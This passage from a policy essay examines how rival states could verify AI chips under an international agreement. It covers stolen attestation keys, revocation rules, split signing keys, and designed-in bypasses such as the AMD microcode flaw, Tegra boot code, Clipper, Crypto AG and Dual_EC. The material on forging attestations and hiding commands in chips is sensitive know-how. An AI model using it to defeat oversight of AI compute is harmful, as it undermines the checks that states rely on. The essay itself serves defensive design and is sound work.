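The companies' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who can rely on the cloud company to keep strangers away from its servers. But under an agreement between rivals, the suspected state owns the servers and has unlimited physical access to them.

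In 2026, Shen and Qin reported extracting the secret seed from one generation of AMD processors using software alone. Since the seed produces the key for every firmware version, an update would not shut out someone who had stolen it. In August, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) listed fixes for a flaw that Shen had reported. AMD said the flaw fell outside its promises because exploiting it required physical access, but that it had decided to fix it anyway. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) presented a small, cheap device that can be fitted in minutes and used to forge TDX attestations.

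Sakurai does not expect a hardware remedy soon, and much of the industry's response has been to prove where a machine is or who owns it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. This helps a customer who wants to be sure that a machine belongs to a reputable cloud company. It does much less for B, which already knows that A owns the machines in A's data centres. Knowing where those machines are would help B only if it had inspectors or cameras at the site.

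### What one stolen key can do

A report signed with an extracted device key passes every check, even if five states certified the key correctly. Keysight (2025) calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere", because a verifier can't tell that the key was stolen.

The damage from one stolen key depends on what the verifier expects. If B accepts reports from any certified chip, A could use one stolen key for thousands of machines. If B keeps a register and expects one series of reports from each chip, a stolen key can hide the work of only one chip, so A would need 10,000 keys to hide a cluster of 10,000 chips. If extracting a key took an hour, ten teams working around the clock would need about six weeks, which is well within a state's means.

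A register helps much less when the aim is to steal a model, because one stolen key is enough for that.

B would probably need other evidence to discover that A was using stolen keys. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest sources such as network taps and power meters. If a chip reported that it was idle while its server drew full power, B would have grounds to ask for an inspection. Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to circumvent both the chips' features and the external devices until much more research is done.

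### Who may revoke a chip

Once B knows a key has been stolen, it can stop trusting reports signed with it. But B can't make other countries do the same unless they share a revocation list.

Today the vendor normally runs the revocation list. Sakurai notes that someone must first report a compromised machine to the vendor, which may then take time to act. CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors run an online service where verifiers can ask about a chip's certificate. A vendor running such a service could tell one government that a chip was revoked and another that it was not.

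A list signed by the states would give everyone the same answer. At one bit per chip, a list covering three million chips would take up 375 kilobytes. The states could sign a new list every week and publish it in a log.

The states would find it harder to agree on who could add a chip to the revocation list. If one signature were enough, A could revoke every chip in B's data centres. Requiring all five signatures suits certification but is a bad rule for revocation, because A could keep its own stolen keys valid by refusing to sign.

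A compromise would let any state suspend a small number of a rival's chips, perhaps one in a thousand, for two weeks while inspectors examined them. Permanent revocation could require the agreement of three of the four states that did not own the chips, so the owner could block it only with the help of two others. During a suspension the chips could keep running, but their reports would not count, so the owner might prefer to switch them off under an inspector's seal.

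The Proof of Cloud Alliance already runs something similar for confidential computing. Its members maintain a signed register that links chips to verified locations, and add entries by majority vote. Sakurai criticises this as costly because it relies on measures such as having members witness machines in person. Rival states probably can't avoid that expense, though a single company reasonably can.

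Revocation is also hard to undo. Caliptra's main identity key can't be replaced, and its certificate runs until the end of the year 9999. If the states had already filled both slots for extra randomness, a chip whose key had leaked could never prove its identity again. Revoking thousands of chips would then nearly disable them, because their owner could no longer use them for work it had to account for.

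If a flaw exposed the attestation keys of an entire chip model, revoking the keys would end attestation on those chips, but leaving them certified would mean accepting reports that anyone with the necessary equipment could forge. Until the states could replace the chips, they would probably have to keep using them and rely on inspectors and external monitoring.

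## What the chip's designer can still do

However the states divide the keys, they rely on the chip to check signatures correctly. The designer writes the permanent code that makes the check, chooses the algorithms and builds the random number generator. If the vendor in A has built a way around the check into its chips, A can run whatever it likes on its own machines, however carefully five states examine and sign every update. People who consider custody the lesser problem base their argument on this risk.

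### Kinds of bypass

| Bypass | What it does | Keys it makes less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code that skips the check | Under some condition, the permanent code starts firmware without verifying it | Firmware signing keys |
| A second accepted key | The chip also accepts signatures from a key that is not on the agreed list | Firmware signing keys |
| A test mode | A mode meant for the factory or for repairs switches off the protection | Firmware signing keys, and often the device key |
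| Predictable random numbers | Someone who knows the pattern can work out keys or nonces that the chip generates | Device keys and certifying keys |
| A weak verification routine | The chip makes the check, but a forgery passes it | Firmware signing keys |
| A component outside the check | Another part of the machine can read or change the chip's memory | Any key whose protection depends on that memory |

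A bypass can be a documented feature. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia lets other companies' devices read its AI chips' memory directly, although its confidential computing mode currently blocks this. A network card with that access would need checking too.

A bypass allows the same actions whether the designer put it there deliberately or by accident, but intent affects who knows about it first and whether the designer wants to repair it.

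### AMD's verification flaw

In February 2025, AMD and Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD's Zen processors check microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor. AMD can change microcode by issuing signed patches. Google's researchers had found they could write their own patches and get the processors to accept them without AMD's private key.

The processor hashes the public key supplied with a patch and compares the result with a stored value, much as in secure boot. It also hashes the patch to check the signature. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that AMD calculated both hashes with CMAC, which is designed to let two people who share a secret key detect changes made by anyone else. But someone who has the key can work through the calculation and add a correction to an altered file so that it produces the original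 result. An ordinary hash function has no key and doesn't allow this.

Every processor needed the same CMAC key to make the check, so extracting it from one processor would expose them all. The researchers found that the key in an old Zen processor was an example from a NIST publication, and that AMD had reused it until at least the fourth Zen generation. With this key, they made public keys that the processors accepted as AMD's, and patches that matched a signature AMD had given to something else. Their demonstration patch made the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time, but marked each 4 as invalid so that careful software would not use it (Openwall, 2025).

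Google's explanation doesn't cover why AMD used an example key. An accident is by far the most likely reason, since a saboteur would normally want a key that nobody else could look up. But the intent is still unknown, and a saboteur might choose this kind of mistake because it could be passed off as an accident.

Split custody of AMD's key would not have stopped the forgers. A chip that counted separate signatures could have failed in the same way if it stored one hash for all five states' public keys and used a hash function as weak as AMD's. A forger could then look for a list of five new keys with the same hash and sign with each of them.

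AMD repaired the flaw by switching to a secure hash function and having a separate security processor install the new check before the main processor could load any patch. AMD says customers can confirm the repair through attestation. According to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), AMD had received no reports of attacks using the flaw. But the repair has been slow to reach machines. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), published fourteen months after the disclosure, explains that a complete fix still requires an update from each computer's manufacturer.

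Using the flaw requires administrator rights, which partly protects an ordinary customer. But the owner of a data centre has those rights, and an owner who wanted to evade an agreement would leave the flaw unpatched. Rivals would also worry about who learns of such flaws first. Google told AMD about this one 131 days before the public disclosure, so for much of that time two American companies knew how to alter processors in other countries' data centres.

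### Boot code that nobody could repair

Nvidia's Tegra chips, which run small devices such as the Nintendo Switch games console, had a flaw in their permanent boot code, which updates could not change. The chips have a recovery mode that loads software over a USB cable and is supposed to accept only signed commands. Temkin (2018), in *Fusée Gelée*, reported that the flaw let an attacker take control of the chip before it had checked anything, then run any software and read the secrets in the chip's fuses. On an AI chip, those secrets could include the device key, so a similar flaw would undermine attestation as well as firmware signing.

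Everything published about the flaw suggests it was an accident. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) called it an "unpatchable blunder". NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, says it affects some Tegra chips released before 2016 and that an attacker needs physical access. A state that owns the chips already has that access, as with the attacks on attestation keys.

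Temkin proposed no solution for devices already in customers' hands. Nvidia had designed the chip so that burning certain fuses could correct the boot code, but the factory blocks access to those fuses when it marks a device as finished. The block is sensible, since anyone who could correct the boot code later could also sabotage it. If the fuses on an AI chip were left accessible for repairs, the states would need to share control of them, as they would with the firmware signing key.

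Some owners could reduce the risk without repairing the code. Cisco used one of the chips in its products and issued an update that permanently disables a function, presumably the recovery mode (Cisco 2018). A state that wanted to keep the flaw would not install such an update.

Temkin also reported that another group appeared to have found the same or an equivalent flaw and planned to sell a product based on it. A designer who plants a bypass therefore can't count on being the only one to use it.

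### Clipper's split keys

The US government's Clipper chip is the closest precedent for split keys in a chip whose owner may want to evade the rules. The government announced it in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority listen. Each chip contained its own 80-bit key, and the government kept a copy split into two parts. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named NIST and a division of the Treasury as the holders, and said that having one part made decryption no easier than having neither.

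*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning, an outside reviewer of the programme, and Smid, who managed it, describes the precautions. Officers from both agencies had to be present whenever a contractor programmed a batch of chips, and the system was designed so that nobody needed to see a key. But each complete key existed briefly in the programming equipment, so the agencies had to trust whoever built that equipment. Both agencies belonged to the US government, so splitting the keys protected citizens from a dishonest official more than it protected foreigners from that government.

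Users could bypass these arrangements without attacking them. Every encrypted call began with a 128-bit access field, which contained the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had received a valid field, but it could not read the encrypted key, so it relied on a 16-bit checksum. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a computer could try random fields until the chip accepted one. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, called this "a very low barrier even in 1993". The users would then have strong encryption, but officials could not recover the call's key from the field, even if they held both parts of the chip's key.

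A random field passes a 16-bit checksum once in 65,536 attempts on average. Denning and Smid estimated that this many attempts would take about 42 minutes. At the same speed, passing a 32-bit checksum would have taken more than five years.

The method was too slow for live telephone calls but could have worked for email. Denning and Smid said that later devices would pause or lock after too many bad fields. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that government researchers had known that users could nullify the access feature and had accepted this as a trade-off. It added that a determined user would more likely encrypt the call with a second device. So the weakness was a known compromise, not an accident or a secret backdoor. That compromise may have been reasonable for wiretaps, because most targets would not bother to get around the access feature, but a state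 evading a limit on AI training would have far more patience and money.

Clipper now comes up in the dispute over security features in exported AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* rejects the comparison. The group, which supports the bill, defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, and says that owners would control the location-checking software and know what it did. The distinction between a published feature and a secret one is fair, but it can't settle a suspicion like China's about the H20, because a buyer can't learn from a published feature what else the chip contains.

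### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, deliberately sold governments machines with hidden weaknesses for decades. Its customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. Miller (2020), in *'The intelligence coup of the century'*, used a leaked CIA history to show that the CIA and West German intelligence bought the company in 1970. They secretly owned it together until the Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA carried on until 2018. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* dates the rigging from 1970, but Miller traces it to a 1967 model whose inner workings the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed.

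This weakness is of the same kind as the predictable random numbers in the table. An encryption machine of this kind produces a long stream of seemingly random characters and combines it with the message. An NSA analyst had realised that a clever mathematician could design a circuit whose stream looked endless but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The machines did not leak their keys, but guarding those keys perfectly would not have protected the customers' messages. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign diplomatic cables and other government messages that the NSA decoded.

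The company made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. A chip vendor could do the same, so B would learn little by examining chips that the vendor had sold to A's allies.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, because they suspected its ties to the West. States like these would have to rely on each other's chips under an AI agreement, and suspicion alone would probably keep them from signing one unless they could examine the designs.

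Other countries used the weakness too. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translated summary of a parliamentary inquiry with added background, says that Swiss intelligence learned of the foreign ownership in 1993 and began collecting technical details so it could break the weak machines itself. Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged the weakened algorithms within their own alliance.

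The inquiry assumed that Swiss authorities had never received the weak machines, and thought it important that they could inspect the equipment they bought or even influence its design. Even so, another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure equipment to the federal government, and the defence ministry learned of it only some time between 2002 and 2008. The ministry could then fix the weakness, while most of Crypto AG's customers never discovered that their machines were weak.

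### The suspected weakness in Dual_EC

Dual_EC was a method of generating random numbers that NIST standardised in 2006 and withdrew in 2014. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened it. Nobody has published proof, but the mathematics shows how someone could have done so even though the design was public.

The generator keeps a secret number s, its state, and uses two public constants, P and Q. At each step it outputs a value calculated from Qˢ and replaces its state with one calculated from Pˢ. For example, in the toy arithmetic used earlier (powers of 8 modulo 103), suppose Q is 8, P is 100 and the state is 4. The output is 8⁴, which is 79, and the new state is 100⁴, which is 81. The next output will be 8⁸¹, which is 30.

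Suppose the designer secretly made P by cubing Q. When the generator outputs 79, the designer cubes it to get 81, which is the generator's new state because (Qˢ)³ = (Q³)ˢ = Pˢ. The designer can then predict the next output, 30, and every later one. Someone who doesn't know about the cubing would have to work out the exponent 3 from 8 and 100, which is easy here but impractical with numbers of realistic size. The real standard uses points on an elliptic curve and drops 16 bits from each output, so the designer would have to try up to 65,536 possibilities.

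Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. They did not claim that anyone had used it. The standard did not convincingly explain where its constants came from. A chip that used such a generator to make its device key would pass every ordinary test of randomness, but anyone who knew the secret relationship might be able to calculate the key from other random numbers the chip had revealed.

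Dual_EC also shows that an outsider can take over a bypass. In December 2015, the network equipment company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Outside researchers then found that an intruder had replaced one of the two Dual_EC constants. The intruder presumably knew the secret relationship between the new constant and the other one.

### Misusing a key compared with using a bypass

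Supporters of joint signing can accept all this evidence and still reasonably reply that a bypass is harder to prepare and target than an attack that misuses a key.

| | Misused signing key | Designed-in bypass |
|---|---|---|
| When someone must prepare it | At any time, even during a crisis | Before the factory makes the chip |
| Whom it can target | One data centre or even one chip | Every chip of that design, unless the designer makes special versions or can send commands to chosen chips |
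| Whether others can repair it | Often, by refusing the file or replacing the firmware | Not if it is in permanent code, and otherwise only if the owner installs the repair |
| What evidence it leaves | A signed file, if somebody keeps a copy | A lasting feature of the chip, hard to find and easy to call a mistake |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. A government that wanted a bypass in most of the world's AI chips would face a similar wait, but one with sole control of a signing key could order malicious firmware the same week it decided to break the agreement.

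A signing key also allows more precise targeting than a flaw in the chip's circuits. In the Apple case, the court ordered Apple to provide software that would run on a single phone. A circuit flaw is present in every chip made from the same design, including those in the designer's own country. If the NSA did weaken Dual_EC, it weakened a standard that American companies used too. Crypto AG avoided this problem by selling different versions to different customers, but a rival could find such differences in chips by comparing them.

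A signed file identifies the state that signed it, and that state can't plausibly claim it did so by accident. But A could load the file on its own chips and then delete it. A bypass in the hardware lasts as long as the chip, so inspectors could find it years later. A could still call it a mistake, and the AMD and Tegra flaws would make that believable.

Key custody and chip bypasses both matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A's vendor has built a usable bypass into the chips. If A holds the signing key alone, the chance that it can alter its chips after the agreement begins is 100%. Splitting the key lowers that chance to 20%, and inspections that would catch three-quarters of bypasses lower it to 5%. If the states carried out the same inspections but left A with the key, the chance would stay at 100%.

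### Bypasses that accept later commands

A chip's designer can build in a fixed flaw, such as a random number generator that always produces predictable numbers, but has to choose in advance what the flaw will do. For flaws of this kind, split custody removes the power to change chips after states sign an agreement, but leaves the power to prepare them beforehand.

If a bypass accepts commands, state A can build it in before the agreement and decide afterwards what to do with it. For example, if A's vendor hides a second accepted key in the chip, A can use that key years later to load firmware that didn't exist when the factory made the chip. A therefore keeps nearly all the power that split custody was meant to remove, and the only other thing it needs is a way to deliver the command.

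A can deliver a command to its own chips whenever it likes. Network controls in B would not help, and B would have to rely on evidence from inspectors, power meters and similar sources to notice the effects.

Reaching B's chips is harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could reduce many worries about backdoors by denying the designer the access needed to exploit them. B could keep A's engineers out of its data centres, load only files that every approver had signed and block unexpected network traffic. These measures work best in an isolated research centre. A data centre that serves the public has to accept data from strangers, and a chip could be built to recognise a command hidden in an ordinary request to an AI model. Even an approved update could carry a short command in one of its signatures, in the way Simmons described.

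Isolating a data centre protects B's secrets better than it protects B's supply of computing power. To steal a model, A needs a route out as well as a route in, and B can watch or cut the route out. But A can shut the chips down just by getting a short message in.

The designer could also add a bypass after the agreement is signed. Vendors introduce new AI chips every year or two, so a ten-year agreement would cover several generations, each giving the designer another chance. Under joint certification, B could refuse to certify a new chip until its engineers had examined the design, without affecting the chips already in use.

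### What would have to accompany split keys

An open design would let B's engineers look for bypasses in the plans. They could see which keys the chip accepts, what its test modes do and how it verifies a signature. A competent reviewer would probably have questioned AMD's use of CMAC as a hash function. Aarne and Petrie name the open projects Caliptra, OpenTitan and seL4 as possible starting points. Vendors are unlikely to publish the design of an entire AI chip, so Aarne and Petrie propose putting the guarantee processor in a separate block with an open design. In their preferred version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, so the states would not need to trust the chip's internal workings. Publishing a design still doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

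Reviewers can read every line of an open design and still miss a weakness like the one suspected in Dual_EC, whose constants were both public. The designers should therefore have to justify each choice, as Aarne and Petrie recommend. They could generate constants by hashing a well-known phrase, which would make it very hard to choose a number with a secret property. Requiring AMD to justify its choice of key would also have exposed its use of an example key.

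An unexplained design choice can be benign. People long suspected that the NSA had weakened the American encryption standard DES by changing some of its internal tables in the 1970s. In the 1990s, one of the designers explained that the tables had been chosen to resist a method of attack that academic researchers had not yet discovered. The NSA wanted to keep that attack secret, so a rule requiring designers to give their reasons might have prevented the improvement, but such a rule is probably still worthwhile for rival states.

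Inspectors can check whether the factory followed the published design by comparing images of a finished chip's circuits with the plans. This could reveal an added key or a special version made for one country, but it is slow and destroys the chip. Some changes are also hard to see. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson showed that a factory could weaken a random number generator by altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without changing the visible layout. Other researchers later detected such changes with an electron microscope, but searching a whole AI chip that closely would be far more work.

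Duplicate processors would help against bypasses that no one has found. With the paired guarantee processors described earlier, a hidden command to A's processor would make its output differ from B's, and the device would lock. Random numbers would need separate handling, since the outputs of two honest generators would not match. The processors could combine the two outputs by exclusive-or, which gives an unpredictable result as long as one generator is honest and both outputs are fixed before either is revealed.

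Under this design, a bypass that would have given control of the chip can only stop it. That is a large improvement for a state worried about stolen models or false reports. It doesn't help a state worried about a shutdown, because A could lock B's chips by commanding its own processor to give wrong answers. Duplicate processors also can't detect false measurements if the same AI chip supplies them to both, so the open processor would still need its own access to the data.

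Aarne and Petrie think tamper protection is a less developed science and much harder for reviewers to check after the fact than software or a processor's logic. They suggest that each bloc could make the physical enclosures for the other bloc's chips, so that each maker wants its enclosures to resist tampering by the user. They don't recommend this exchange for the guarantee processor, because of the danger of planted licensing flaws mentioned earlier.
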